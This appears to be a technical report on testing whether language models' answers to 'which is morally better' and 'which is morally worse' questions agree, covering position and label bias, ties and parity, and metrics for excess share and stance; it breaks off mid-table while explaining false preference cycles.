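# Asking "Which Is Worse" and "Which Is Better" in Language Model Moral Judgments

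## What the two questions ask and when two answers agree

People ask large language models moral questions, and researchers study the answers to learn which moral preferences the models express. One common method is pairwise comparison, in which the researcher describes a situation, offers two actions and has the model pick one. The researcher can ask for the morally better action or the morally worse one. If a model's answers to the two questions express a single judgment of the pair, it should name one action as better and the other as worse. Some research on models' values assumes that the answers agree in this way.

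Suppose a teacher catches a student cheating on a final exam. The teacher can report the student to the school or handle the matter privately, with a zero on the paper, a stern talk and nothing in the student's file. Reasonable people differ about which is better. Data sets used to test language models contain similar pairs. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) includes a police officer who catches a best friend stealing clothes and can either file a report or only talk to the friend. *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues) also uses a cheating student, but the alternative to notifying the administration is to assault the student, which makes the question easier.

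If we ask a model which of the teacher's two actions is morally better and, in a separate conversation, which is morally worse, four outcomes are possible.

| "Which is morally better?" | "Which is morally worse?" | How the answers fit together |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Deal privately | Complementary, in favor of reporting |
| Deal privately | Report | Complementary, in favor of dealing privately |
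| Report | Report | The model names reporting twice |
| Deal privately | Deal privately | The model names the private route twice |

A question's *polarity* is positive if it asks for the better option and negative if it asks for the worse one. Two answers are *complementary* when the model names one option as better and the other as worse.

Complementary answers can still be bad answers. A model that consistently favored assaulting the student would pass this test. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark for models that grade the output of other models, also separates stability from correctness. A grader that is wrong on every item gets a perfect stability score if it gives the same wrong answers under two equivalent wordings.

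The two questions are asked in separate conversations because, in a shared one, the model could read its first answer and simply give the other option the second time. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) explains, for a set of moral ratings, that a model cannot coordinate its answers across calls that share no memory, so agreement between them has to come from something stable in the model.

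The table has only four rows because the question is a *forced choice*. The prompt demands one of the two options and nothing else, often with an instruction such as "Respond solely with A or B." A model that follows the instruction cannot answer that the two actions are equally good, or that it depends on how old the student is. This is convenient for counting, and it has a cost. Suppose that nothing in the model favors either action, so that each answer is in effect a coin toss. Half of all pairs of answers will then name the same action twice. An undecided person under the same instruction would do no better, and nobody would accuse that person of holding contradictory moral views. (Complementarity also presupposes that "better" and "worse" are opposite ends of one scale, which needs an argument of its own.)

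### Single answers and shares

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, such as "report" on one run and "deal privately" on the next, and undecided models are only the extreme case of this. The model computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next, rather than retrieving a single stored answer, and software then draws a piece according to those probabilities.

Researchers therefore work with shares of answers. Scherrer and colleagues put each question to a model several times, clearing the conversation between questions, and drew ten answers per wording for hard scenarios and five for easy ones. They used the share of answers naming an action to estimate the probability that the model chooses it. Instead of repeating questions, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, read the probabilities directly from the first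 piece of text in the answer. *ABHBench* (2026), a benchmark of dilemmas between humans and androids, repeats every choice a fixed number of times under every possible order of the options. It also holds the model's record of earlier choices constant so that the prompt doesn't change from run to run and the counts come from one distribution.

For shares, the requirement is that the share of answers naming reporting as better and the share naming it as worse add up to 100%. For example, if 60% of answers to the positive question name reporting and 40% of answers to the negative question do, the shares are perfectly complementary.

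Even when a model's shares fit together exactly, its individual answers to the two questions can conflict. If we draw one answer to each question at random, the chance that both name reporting is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%, and the chance that both name the private route is 0.4 × 0.6, also 24%. So 48% of the pairs name the same action twice. Even with shares of 95% and 5%, nearly one pair in ten does so. One screenshot of a model calling the same action better and worse is therefore weak evidence of anything, unless the model's answers hardly vary from run to run.

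Shares that add up to 100% show that a model's answers to the two questions are compatible, but not that the model has a preference. A model with no preference would have shares of 50% and 50%, which also add up to 100%.

*JudgeSense* separates disagreement caused by wording from disagreement caused by random sampling. It gives each item to the same model four times, twice under each of two wordings. Agreement between identical prompts is the baseline, and only the drop below that baseline counts as an effect of the wording. The two wordings always ask in the same direction, so the scores do not measure the effect of switching between "better" and "worse", but the same control applies directly to that comparison.

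### Four changes to one prompt

A researcher can alter the teacher question in several ways without changing the teacher, the student or the two actions. Four of these alterations are easy to confuse. The table below shows the prompt after each one, along with the answer that fits a preference for reporting.

| Change | Prompt | Fitting answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Which is morally better? A. Report. B. Deal privately. | A (report) |
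| Order | Which is morally better? B. Deal privately. A. Report. | A (report) |
| Labels | Which is morally better? B. Report. A. Deal privately. | B (report) |
| Polarity | Which is morally worse? A. Report. B. Deal privately. | B (deal privately) |
| Negation | "The teacher should not report the student." Agree or disagree? | Disagree |

The letter B appears twice in the last column and stands for opposite actions. Anyone who scores letters alone will go wrong here.

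Changing the order and labels of the options tests for two biases unrelated to morality. *Position bias* is a tendency to name the option in a given place, whatever its content. *Label bias*, which Zhou and colleagues call selection bias, is a tendency to answer with a certain label, such as "A", whatever option it stands for. Zhou and colleagues separate the two by altering a pair of options in three ways. They swap whole lines, so that each action keeps its letter but changes place. They swap only the letters, so that each action keeps its place but changes letter. They also swap the texts under fixed letters, so that each action changes both place and letter.

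Each habit goes undetected by one of these tests. A model that always answers "A" picks the same action when the lines move, because the letter moves with the action. A model that always picks the top line picks the same action when the letters change. Either model would look consistent to a researcher who ran only the test that cannot detect its habit.

The same habits can make a model appear to fail on "worse". If "better" is replaced with "worse" but the options keep their order and labels, a model that always answers "A" will choose reporting both times. It will seem to have missed the change of word, when it actually chose by label. A good test of polarity therefore has to vary order and labels as well.

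This report is mainly about replacing "better" with "worse", and the clearest template for that comes from outside ethics. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) show a model two summaries of a text and ask which has better coherence, then which has worse coherence, leaving every other word unchanged. They treat swapping the order of the summaries as a separate change. After a swap, the model should still pick the same summary, a property they call commutativity. When "better" becomes "worse", the model should pick the other summary, which they call *negation invariance*. The name is slightly misleading, because the question about summaries doesn't contain the word "not".

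A model that names the same option twice is therefore consistent if only the order of the options changed, but inconsistent if the question's polarity changed between "worse" and "better". Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one of its question templates had the reverse polarity of the others. Models that answered both kinds of question correctly gave opposite answers, and the benchmark counted those as disagreement.

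A change in the answer word also doesn't always mean a change in polarity. *Right vs. Right* (2024) includes a scenario in which a woman discovers that her brother is cheating on his wife, and either urges him to come clean or keeps his secret. Some of the prompts ask directly for a choice. Others use a yes/no format, asking whether the first action is better than the second and then repeating the question with the actions swapped. A consistent model's answer changes from yes to no, or from no to yes, because the order has changed, though both questions ask about "better".

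Adding "not" to a proposal is different again, because the question then concerns one action instead of two. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) pairs statements of the form "They should X" and "They should not X" and asks for agreement or disagreement with each. Someone who agrees that the teacher should report the student has to disagree that the teacher should not. But someone who thinks the teacher is free to do either can consistently reject both statements. Elkins and Chun note that the statements are contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false. A forced choice between two actions does not allow rejecting both answers, since anyone who does not call reporting worse has to call the private route worse.

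Other studies reverse questions in related ways. Huang sets "approve" against "oppose". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which studies when models decide to use a tool, replaces the question of whether using it is wise with whether it is unwise, so "no" now means "go ahead". These questions call for a yes or a no, and Huang points out that the answer combines the verdict on the action, the word "yes" or "no", and that word's position among the printed answers. Any of the three could explain an unexpected reply to the reversed question. These experiments are relevant to "better" and "worse", but they test a different, though related, change in wording.

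### Why a mismatch matters

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 times which of the teacher's actions is better, and 80 answers name reporting. The researcher could take this as evidence that the model puts fairness ahead of leniency. A colleague then asks 100 times which action is worse. If 20 answers name reporting, the two results agree. If 50 do, the model shows no preference under the second wording. If 80 do, the preference is reversed, and the colleague has equally strong evidence that the model puts leniency ahead of fairness.

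A model's *stance* is its preference between two options after averaging over wording, order and labels so that their effects cancel. In the average over the two wordings, an answer that calls the private route worse counts as support for reporting. Support for reporting is then 80% in the case where the claim held up, 65% where the preference vanished (the average of 80% and 50%), and 50% where it reversed (the average of 80% and 20%).

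An average of 50% can come from a model that picks at random under both wordings, or from one that always names reporting, both as better and as worse. The first model has no preference, while the second model's apparent preference depends entirely on the wording. Because both models have the same stance, a stance is worth reporting only with a measure of how far the two wordings disagree.

The problem also affects comparisons between models and between studies. Huang observes that an apparent difference in values means little if an equivalent format would reverse it, and moral studies do not all ask in the same direction. Wasson and colleagues ask only which of two violations is worse, and they rank moral principles by how wrong it is to breach them. Scherrer and colleagues ask mainly which action the model would take. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*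 (2026) uses dilemmas about self-driving cars in which the model selects the person to sacrifice, and its records store that person as the "winner" of the comparison. A reader who takes "winner" to mean the person the model would rather save will read the whole ranking in reverse. Even a reader who knows which direction each study asks in has to assume that the two kinds of question get complementary answers before comparing their rankings.

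Outside research, people usually don't choose the wording of a moral question deliberately. Elkins and Chun, writing about "should" and "should not", describe two people who give a chatbot the same facts, phrase their questions in opposite ways and get opposite advice, confidently stated in both cases. They also describe an analyst whose choice of phrase determines which recommendation a committee sees. The same could happen with "better" and "worse". A teacher who types "Would it be better to report him or to handle it myself?" and a colleague who types "Which would be worse?" are asking for help with the same decision, and neither is likely to try the other's wording as a check.

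## Is "worse" the exact opposite of "better"?

The demand for complementary answers rests on an argument with four premises. Take any two options, A and B.

1. (Converse) A is better than B exactly when B is worse than A.
2. (Same standard) The respondent applies the same standard to both questions.
3. (Strict ranking) By that standard, the respondent ranks one option strictly above the other.
4. (Report) In naming an option, the respondent reports that ranking.

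Suppose the teacher's colleague thinks it is better to report the student than to deal with him privately. When someone asks her which action is better, she says reporting. By Converse, dealing with him privately is worse, and since her standard hasn't changed, that is her answer when someone asks which action is worse. If any of the premises fails, her answers can differ from this pattern without her views being contradictory.

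Strict ranking is a claim about the respondent, not about ethics. There may be a fact about which action is better, but if she has no view about it, that fact can't make her answers to the two questions consistent.

### One relation, two words

In formal work, Converse is built into the notation. Logicians who study preference write A ≻ B, which by long tradition stands for both "A is better than B" and "B is worse than A", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). They also usually treat asymmetry as part of the symbol's meaning, so A ≻ B rules out B ≻ A. Anyone who accepts both conventions contradicts herself if she calls reporting both better and worse than the private route.

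A convention among logicians doesn't settle how English works. Hansson (2001), in *The Structure of Values and Norms*, stresses that a formal language always simplifies the ordinary one, and he gives an example of two equivalent descriptions that leave different impressions. You would rather receive 100 tomorrow than 50. Receiving 100 is logically the same as either receiving 100 and losing all your money to a robber the day after, or receiving 100 and not losing it. The longer description doesn't sound clearly preferable to receiving 50, because it draws attention to the robber and seems to imply that each of the two possibilities is preferable to 50. Hansson still treats equivalent descriptions as interchangeable, because the logic would lose too much simplicity and strength without that rule. "Better" and "worse" could likewise be logically equivalent but direct attention to different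 features of the options.

Converse also faces a more direct doubt. *Detaching Betterness From Value* (Rønnow-Rasmussen, 2023) reports that the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished two senses of "better". The converse of the first is "worse", while the second means "good to a higher degree" and has "less good" as its converse. If two nurses both give excellent care and one is slightly more attentive, we might call the other's care less good but hesitate to call it worse.

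The second sense can't cover every comparison, because the better of two things needn't be good. Burning your thumb is better than burning your whole hand, to use Rønnow-Rasmussen's example. He is also inclined to think that one thing can be better than another when neither is good or bad in itself. Opponents reply that a comparison of value needs some goodness or badness to compare. This section doesn't need to settle that dispute. Converse looks safe for the plain comparative sense, in which "better" means only "higher in the ranking". It is harder to work out what else people convey when they say "worse".

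### What "worse" presupposes

"The steak is better than the chicken, but both are bad" is fine, but "The chicken is worse than the steak, but both are good" sounds wrong. If A is better than B, both could be bad. If B is worse than A, then B must be bad, and A may be bad too. The linguist Adrienne Lehrer gave this general rule in 1985, in a list of eight differences between the members of pairs like "good" and "bad". hellog〜英語史ブログ's *#1804. gradable antonym の意味論* (2014), a post on a Japanese blog about the history of English, gives the full list.

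The logic of ranking doesn't predict this. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives two ways to define "bad" from a ranking. Under the first, something is bad if it is worse than its own negation, and under the second, if it is worse than something neutral. Under either definition, an option can rank below another without being bad, just as the second-tallest building in a city needn't be short.

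Height is the usual example in the linguistics of such adjectives. "John is tall" conveys that his height passes some threshold, while "John is taller than Sue" doesn't, since both could be short. Brasoveanu and Rett (2017), in *Evaluativity across adjective and construction types*, call a phrase *evaluative* if it conveys that the threshold has been passed. A test from Manfred Bierwisch's work is whether a longer sentence, such as "John is as tall as Sue", entails the plain "John is tall". It doesn't, but "John is as short as Sue" does entail that both are short. Questions follow the same pattern. We can ask "How tall is John?" whether he is tall or short, but someone who asks "How short is John?" already takes him to be short.

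So negative adjectives often carry an evaluation that their positive partners lack. By the standard account, however, "shorter" is an exception and is as neutral as "taller". "Worse" isn't neutral in this way, and for that reason D. A. Cruse, another linguist, placed "good" and "bad" in a different class of opposites from "long" and "short". With "hot" and "cold" both comparatives carry an evaluation: people don't normally call one of two cold drinks "hotter". With "good" and "bad" only the negative one does. (Speakers vary, and some do accept "worse" for the lesser of two good things.)

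Under Lehrer's rule, a comparative statement implies only that the lower option is bad. But someone who asks "Which is worse, A or B?" treats both answers as open. Either answer would imply that the option it names is bad, so a listener would naturally assume that the speaker thinks poorly of both. A respondent who is forced to choose can't object to that assumption.

Brasoveanu and Rett ran experiments on how people read adjectives in different constructions and concluded that evaluativity is probably a matter of degree. Contrary to the standard account, their participants were willing to infer from "Sue is taller than Bill" that Sue is tall. The researchers think evaluativity is sometimes an inference that listeners draw from context, not a fixed part of the meaning. If that carries over to ethics, "better" may faintly suggest that the better option is good, and "worse" may suggest badness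 more strongly to some readers than to others. The experiments tested descriptive adjectives, so they apply to swapping "better" and "worse" in moral questions only by analogy.

The two questions can also be asked about a pair of kind acts, such as spending Saturday with a lonely neighbor and cooking her meals for the week. "Which is morally better?" is an ordinary question here, but "Which is morally worse?" is strange because neither act is bad, so a cooperative listener has to interpret it. The listener might take "worse" to mean "less good", and then the two answers will be complementary. Or the listener might look for something bad in the acts. A whole day's visit could be both the greater kindness and the greater intrusion, and the listener would then call it better because of how much it helps and worse because of how much it might impose. Each answer is right by its own standard,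 and the two don't contradict each other, because the assumption that failed is Same standard.

The problem mostly goes away when both acts are lies. Suppose a job applicant exaggerates his experience, and a landlord hides a gas leak from her tenants. "Which is worse?" sounds natural here, and nearly everyone will name the landlord's lie. "Which is better?" is a little stilted, but by Lehrer's rule it doesn't commit anyone to calling the applicant's lie good. A listener who hears approval in "better" may balk at the question, but both questions require her to judge how wrong each lie is.

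A mismatch is therefore better evidence of inconsistency for pairs of wrongs than for pairs of good acts. The teacher's dilemma falls in between, because a person can think both ways of handling the student are decent. Replacing "worse" with "less good" would only bias the question the other way. Asking which action ranks lower, and stating the standard for the ranking, would be more neutral.

### Ties, gaps and parity

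A respondent might not rank either option above the other. In the simplest case, she considers them equally good. She would then think "reporting is better" and "reporting is worse" are both false, so a forced choice makes her answer each question with a statement she thinks is false.

She may also have no settled comparison. Economists and decision theorists commonly assume that preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people often neither have nor need complete preferences in everyday life. Someone who must pick one of five objects and knows which she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four.

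The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of such gaps, according to whether and how they can be closed. In the first kind, more information or reflection would close the gap in exactly one way. For example, the colleague might not have thought about what a report does to a student's record. In the second, the gap could be closed in several ways, and nothing yet determines which she would reach. In the third, the gap can't be closed, because the options have advantages that she can't compare on a common scale. The encyclopedia's examples include choosing between the death of a friend and the deaths of two acquaintances, or between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

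The philosopher Ruth Chang has a well-known argument that not every hard case is a tie. Suppose the colleague can't rank reporting above or below the private route. The school then improves its procedure slightly, say by letting the student bring a parent to the hearing, which makes reporting a little better than it was. If the two actions had been exactly equal before, reporting would now be the better one, because anything better than one of two equals is also better than the other. But the colleague may well find the choice as hard as ever, in which case the actions weren't equal to begin with.

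Chang concludes that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls this fourth relation *parity*. Those who reject parity can say that the options are incomparable, or that one is better and the colleague doesn't know which. Either way, the argument shows that failing to rank two options is different from ranking them equal.

Some philosophers explain parity as a case in which a person may rationally prefer either of two options. On this view, the colleague could name reporting as better on Monday and as worse on Tuesday, and each answer would express a permissible preference. She still couldn't hold both preferences at once, because each permissible ranking is asymmetric.

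In all of these cases, asking each question once can't show that a respondent is incoherent, because she may have chosen arbitrarily both times and happened to give the same answer. Repeating the questions helps, because a respondent who chooses at random with equal odds will answer "reporting" to both questions in only a quarter of pairs. The chance that she does so in ten independent pairs in a row is less than one in a million.

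Repeated trials can rule out chance but not ties, because a respondent might break ties by a rule, such as naming whichever action involves more people. She would then name reporting every time, as both better and worse, while holding that the two actions are exactly equal. Changing the order and labels of the options would expose a habit tied to position or to the letter "A", but not a habit tied to what the actions are. Repeated trials therefore show that the wording controls her answers in a stable way, but not whether she ranks one action above the other.

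A researcher can investigate this by allowing "equally good" and "I can't compare them" as answers, or by using Chang's method of improving one option step by step. If the school's procedure becomes plainly fair and helpful while the private route stays the same, a tie soon stops being a plausible explanation. If a respondent still names reporting as both better and worse, the contradiction has some other cause.

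### Saving, sacrificing and refusing

Report is the premise that researchers are most likely to take for granted. As we have just seen, people sometimes pick an option in a forced choice without judging anything. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. On that view, a pick would be a preference even if no judgment lay behind it. Economists have largely not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Even on his view, an answer to the negative question wouldn't by itself be a preference, because naming reporting as the worse action isn't choosing it. We can count that answer as a preference for the private route only if we first interpret it as a judgment.

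The premise fails in a different way when a researcher replaces "worse" with a verb that sounds equally negative. Suppose a rescuer can reach only one of two drowning swimmers, a child and an elderly surgeon, and thinks it is more important for the child to live. Here are four questions and the answers that fit this view.

| Question | Fitting answer |
|---|---|
| Whose survival would be better? | The child's |
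| Whose death would be worse? | The child's |
| Whom would you save? | The child |
| Whom would you sacrifice? | The surgeon |

"Worse" and "sacrifice" are both negative words, but asking whose death is worse should get a different answer from asking whom to sacrifice. A model that chooses to sacrifice the surgeon in one of the self-driving car dilemmas from *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* hasn't called the surgeon's death worse.

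Even the last two rows of the table are not exact reversals of each other. Saving someone means helping them, while sacrificing someone sounds like causing a death, or at least like giving up one person for the sake of another. Many people think that killing is harder to justify than failing to rescue, and a rescuer who shares that view can say that she would save the child and sacrifice nobody. She may also have particular duties. If she is the surgeon's daughter, she may swim to her father and still readily admit that the child's death would be worse. Her choice shows what she would do as his daughter, which is separate from how she ranks the two deaths impartially.

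A logical principle called contraposition would justify the step from doing to not doing. Under this principle, if p is better than q, then not-q is better than not-p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among several principles, some of which are controversial. Duties give a reason to doubt it. Suppose you could give $100 to famine relief and could also repay $100 that you owe a friend. You may think the gift is the better deed. By contraposition, failing to repay your friend would then be better than failing to give. That seems backwards, because you owed the money to your friend, not to the charity.

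The trouble disappears if you have only $100 and must either repay it or give it. Not repaying is then the same as giving, so the two comparisons are equivalent. The drowning case has the same structure if the rescuer must save exactly one swimmer. The reversal from "save" to "not save" would then be logically valid, and the remaining gap between "not save" and "sacrifice" comes from agency.

The question "Which would you refuse to do?" introduces a threshold between permissible and impermissible options. *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics* (Hansson, 2002) connects permission to ranking through the principle that anything better than a permissible option is also permissible. This principle fixes the order in which options become impermissible, but not where the threshold lies. If A is better than B, both may be permissible, only A may be, or neither may be.

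| What the respondent considers permissible | "Which is worse?" | "Which would you refuse to do?" |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | B | Neither |
| Only A | B | B |
| Neither | B | Both |

The two questions get the same answer only in the middle row. In the other rows, a forced choice makes the respondent refuse something she otherwise wouldn't, or accept something she would otherwise refuse.

Hansson's principle is also much less plausible when people rank outcomes instead of actions. In a standard example, a doctor could kill one patient and use his organs to save five others. You can believe that five survivors are a better outcome than one and still refuse to kill. You would then name the five deaths when asked which outcome is worse, but the killing when asked which action you would refuse. These answers are consistent, but they would look contradictory in a data set that recorded both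 as "rejections".

### When a mismatch is a real inconsistency

In the teacher example, suppose a researcher asks which action is morally better, all things considered, and which is morally worse, all things considered, and explains that "worse" means only "lower in the ranking". Suppose also that the respondent understands both questions, since misreading "worse" would be a mistake about the question, not about ethics. The respondent may say that the actions are equal or that it can't compare them, but it does neither. It presents its answers as judgments of the two actions, not as predictions of what it would do. If it then names reporting as the better action and also as the worse one, it has asserted both A ≻ B and B ≻ A, which asymmetry forbids.

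If a respondent's answers vary from run to run, showing that it is inconsistent requires repeated trials that vary the order and labels of the options. The details of the case also need to stay fixed. A respondent who imagines a frightened first-time offender when answering one question and a habitual cheat when answering the other has judged two different cases, and both judgments may be sensible.

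## How to measure whether the two answers match

To find out whether a model contradicts itself about a pair of actions, researchers ask it both questions many times. When they summarize the answers, they should distinguish contradiction from indecision and from a habit of choosing the option listed first. Two numbers per pair are mostly enough to do this.

### Excess share and stance

Let X be one option of the pair. Let c be the share of answers to the "better" question that name X, and let r be the share of answers to the "worse" question that name X. The *excess share* is c + r − 1, and the *stance* is c − r.

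If the answers are complementary, c and r add up to 1 and the excess share is zero. A positive excess share means that the model names X too often across the two questions, and a negative one means that it names the other option too often. The stance is positive if the model favors X and zero if it favors neither option. Both numbers run from −1 to 1. (To turn a percentage of support into a stance, double it and subtract one. In the teacher's case, 80% support for reporting is a stance of 0.60.)

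Here are the three versions of the teacher's case again, with an undecided model added in the last row.

| Reporting named better (c) | Reporting named worse (r) | Excess share | Stance | Chance that two answers name the same action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.60 | 32% |
| 80% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 0.60 | 0 | 68% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The last column is the measure most people would think of first. It equals (1 + excess² − stance²)/2, so it rises both as the excess share grows and as the stance weakens. The second and fourth rows have the same rate, although the model in the second row gives answers that depend on the wording and the model in the fourth is merely undecided. The negation invariance score of Liu and colleagues counts how often a model's judgment reverses with the question, and any such count has this ambiguity if the answers vary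 from run to run.

The sign of the excess share depends on which option we call X. If reporting has an excess share of 0.30, the private route has one of −0.30. This doesn't matter for a single pair, but real excesses will cancel out if a researcher picks X arbitrarily for each pair and averages over many pairs. Huang, who compared "approve" with "oppose", avoids this by choosing X in every dilemma before collecting answers, and X is always the course that accepts a sacrifice or a broken rule for the greater good.

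X can be the option the model calls better more often, as long as separate runs determine which option that is. If the same runs are used to choose X and to measure the excess, chance alone creates an excess. For example, if a model tosses a fair coin for every answer and answers each question ten times, the option with more "better" answers will on average have about 62% of them, while its share of "worse" answers will average 50%. This gives a spurious excess share of 0.12.

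Huang's formulas look like the reverse of the ones above, and it is worth seeing why they agree. Huang takes two versions of a question and records the share of answers *supporting* the designated course under each, p₊ and p₋. The stance is then p₊ + p₋ − 1, and the bias is p₊ − p₋. In the better/worse case, p₊ is c. An answer supports X under the "worse" question when it names the other option, so p₋ is 1 − r. Substituting gives

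- p₊ + p₋ − 1 = c + (1 − r) − 1 = c − r, the stance;
- p₊ − p₋ = c − (1 − r) = c + r − 1, the excess share.

The sum of Huang's two shares gives the stance and their difference gives the excess, while the reverse is true for c and r. Using r in place of p₋ therefore turns preferences into biases. For example, a perfectly consistent model with c = 80% and r = 20% would show a "bias" of 0.60 and no stance. Huang warns about the same mistake for "approve" and "oppose", where grouping the two "yes" answers together counts the stance as bias.

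### Crossing the question with order and labels

Suppose a researcher asks both questions about X with X printed first, and then asks both again with X printed second. X keeps the letter "A" throughout, so only its position changes. This is a two-by-two design that combines each question with each order.

| | X named better | X named worse | Excess share | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X printed first | 80% | 50% | +0.30 | 0.30 |
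| X printed second | 60% | 30% | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| Average | 70% | 40% | +0.10 | 0.30 |

A researcher who ran only the first row would conclude that the model names X too often, and one who ran only the second would conclude that it names X too rarely, but they would agree on the model's stance.

Position bias explains the spread. Moving X to the top raises its shares of "better" and "worse" answers by 20 points each, so the model picks the top option more often whichever question it is asked. If being on top had made the model judge X more favorably, X would have gained "better" answers and lost "worse" ones.

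The position effect is half the difference between the two excess shares, (0.30 − (−0.10))/2 = 0.20. The remainder is half their sum, (0.30 − 0.10)/2 = 0.10. Adding the position effect to the remainder gives the excess with X first, 0.30, and subtracting it gives the excess with X second, −0.10. Huang uses the same arithmetic to split the gap between "approve" and "oppose" into a part due to print order and a part that remains when the two orders are balanced.

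Another model also gives X 80% of "better" answers when X is first and 60% when it is second, but gives X 30% of "worse" answers when first and 50% when second. The averages are the same as before, 70% and 40%, but the excess share is +0.10 in both rows, and the stance is 0.50 with X first and 0.10 with X second. This model judges whichever action comes first more favorably, rather than just naming the top line. The averages alone can't distinguish the two models, so it's a good idea to publish all four cells.

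An excess of 0.10 remained in the original table after averaging over the two orders. X was always labeled "A", so the excess could be label bias. To check, the researcher runs everything again with X labeled "B", which makes eight cells in all (two questions, two orders, two labelings). The rows might look like this:

| Place and label of X | X named better | X named worse | Excess share | Stance |
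|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, "A" | 80% | 50% | +0.30 | 0.30 |
| Second, "A" | 60% | 30% | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| First, "B" | 70% | 40% | +0.10 | 0.30 |
| Second, "B" | 50% | 20% | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average | 65% | 35% | 0 | 0.30 |

The excess averages +0.10 when X is labeled "A" and −0.10 when X is labeled "B", so the label accounts for all of the remaining excess. The model favors X to the same degree in every row, and its answers are complementary once X gains no advantage from its position or label.

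The new rows could also have matched the old ones, with 80% and 50% for X in first place and 60% and 30% in second. The average excess would then have stayed at +0.10. Neither order nor labels could explain it, so the model would be naming X itself too often. The counterpart in Huang's design is verdict attachment, a pull toward the affirmative verdict that remains when words, labels and order are balanced. A choice between two actions has no affirmative answer, so here the remaining pull is toward one of the actions. A model can show such a pull if it overlooks the word "worse".

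### What happens when a model overlooks "worse"

A model shows polarity blindness if it answers "which is worse" as if the question were "which is better", or the reverse. Suppose a model sometimes treats "worse" as "better" but has no other fault.

Let p be the probability that the model names X when it answers the question "which is better". Under "which is worse", a fraction q of its answers ignore the polarity. Those answers name X with probability p. The remaining fraction, 1 − q, are proper answers to the question and name X with probability 1 − p. So

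- c = p
- r = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)
- excess share = c + r − 1 = q(2p − 1)

For example, suppose the model favors X with probability 0.9 and overlooks the word "worse" a quarter of the time. X gets 90% of the "better" answers. It gets 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30% of the "worse" answers, but would get 10% if the two sets of answers were complementary. The excess share is 0.20, as the formula gives (0.25 × 0.8).

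The fault also shrinks the stance. By the same algebra, c − r is (1 − q)(2p − 1), so when q is 0.25, a stance that should be 0.80 is measured as 0.60. If every "worse" answer ignores the polarity, the stance is zero, however strong the model's preference. A researcher who has good reason to think that polarity blindness is the only fault can recover q by dividing the excess share by 2c − 1, which here gives 0.20/0.80 = 0.25.

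At p = 0.5 the excess share is zero for every value of q, because a model with no preference gives the same mix of answers whether or not it ignores the word "worse". When p is close to 0.5, the excess is small and very hard to detect. With p = 0.55 and q = 0.25 it is only 0.025, and a researcher would need about 3,200 answers to each question to make that twice its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance). With p = 0.9 and the same q, about 30 answers to each are enough. This is a problem for research on morality, because the dilemmas that interest philosophers are often the ones on which a model's answers are divided. A test for polarity blindness should therefore include some pairs with an obvious answer, such as the landlord who hides a gas leak and the applicant who exaggerates his experience.

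If the model also misreads "better" as "worse" in a fraction q′ of its "better" answers, the excess share becomes (q − q′)(2p − 1), which is zero when q = q′. The stance shrinks further, to (1 − q − q′)(2p − 1). A model that confuses the two words often, and equally in both directions, would therefore have perfectly complementary shares and look like a model with mild preferences. Obvious cases help here too, because a weak stance on them is a sign that the model may be confusing the words.

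### How near-certain answers hide a bias

Polarity blindness is easiest to see where the model's preference is strong. Biases toward a position, a label or an answer word are usually easiest to see where the preference is weak. A model that is almost sure of its answer will give it in any format, so a small bias changes its answer only when the two options are nearly tied.

This is partly a matter of arithmetic. The sizes of the stance and the excess share can't add up to more than 1, so a pair with a stance of 0.90 has room for an excess of at most 0.10 in either direction. Huang gives a fuller account in the form of a simple model of the respondent. Let θ be the model's stance, which Huang estimates separately by having it rate each course on a numerical scale. The two versions of the question push the answer in opposite directions by an amount m, and a width s determines how sharply the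 answers change around the tie:

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. If m = 0.1 and s = 0.2, the two versions get 62% and 38% support at a tie (θ = 0), a bias of 0.24. At θ = 0.8, the same push results in 98.9% and 97.1% support, a bias of about 0.02.

A model can therefore look unbiased when it isn't, either because the researcher picked easy dilemmas or because s is very small. When s is very small, the model's answers switch from one option to the other right at the tie, so the push matters in hardly any dilemmas. Huang found both robust near-zero gaps and near-zero gaps that masked a bias. Huang's formula is for approving and opposing a proposal, and "better" and "worse" may not follow the same curve, but the logic applies to any format effect that acts as a fixed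 push on the answer.

If a researcher has many pairs, plotting each pair's excess share against its stance helps separate the two kinds of fault. With polarity blindness at a constant q, the points fall on a sloping straight line through zero. If q = 0.25, for example, the excess is always a third of the stance. A fixed push toward one answer produces a hump that is highest where the stance is near zero and flat at both ends. The hump appears only if X is always in the favored place or always has the favored label, because balancing cancels these pushes.

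### How mixed questions create false cycles

Before combining pairwise answers into a ranking, researchers usually check that the answers are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. A *cycle*, in which C beats A instead, is a classic sign of incoherent preferences. If a data set contains both kinds of question, polarity blindness can produce cycles in a model's answers even when its preferences are coherent.

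With a third option added, the teacher can report the student (A), deal with him privately (B) or do nothing (C). A model might always rank these options in that order but ignore the word "worse".

| Question | The model names | The researcher records |
|---|---|---|
| Which is better, A or B? | A | A beats B |
| Which is better, B or C? | B | B beats C |
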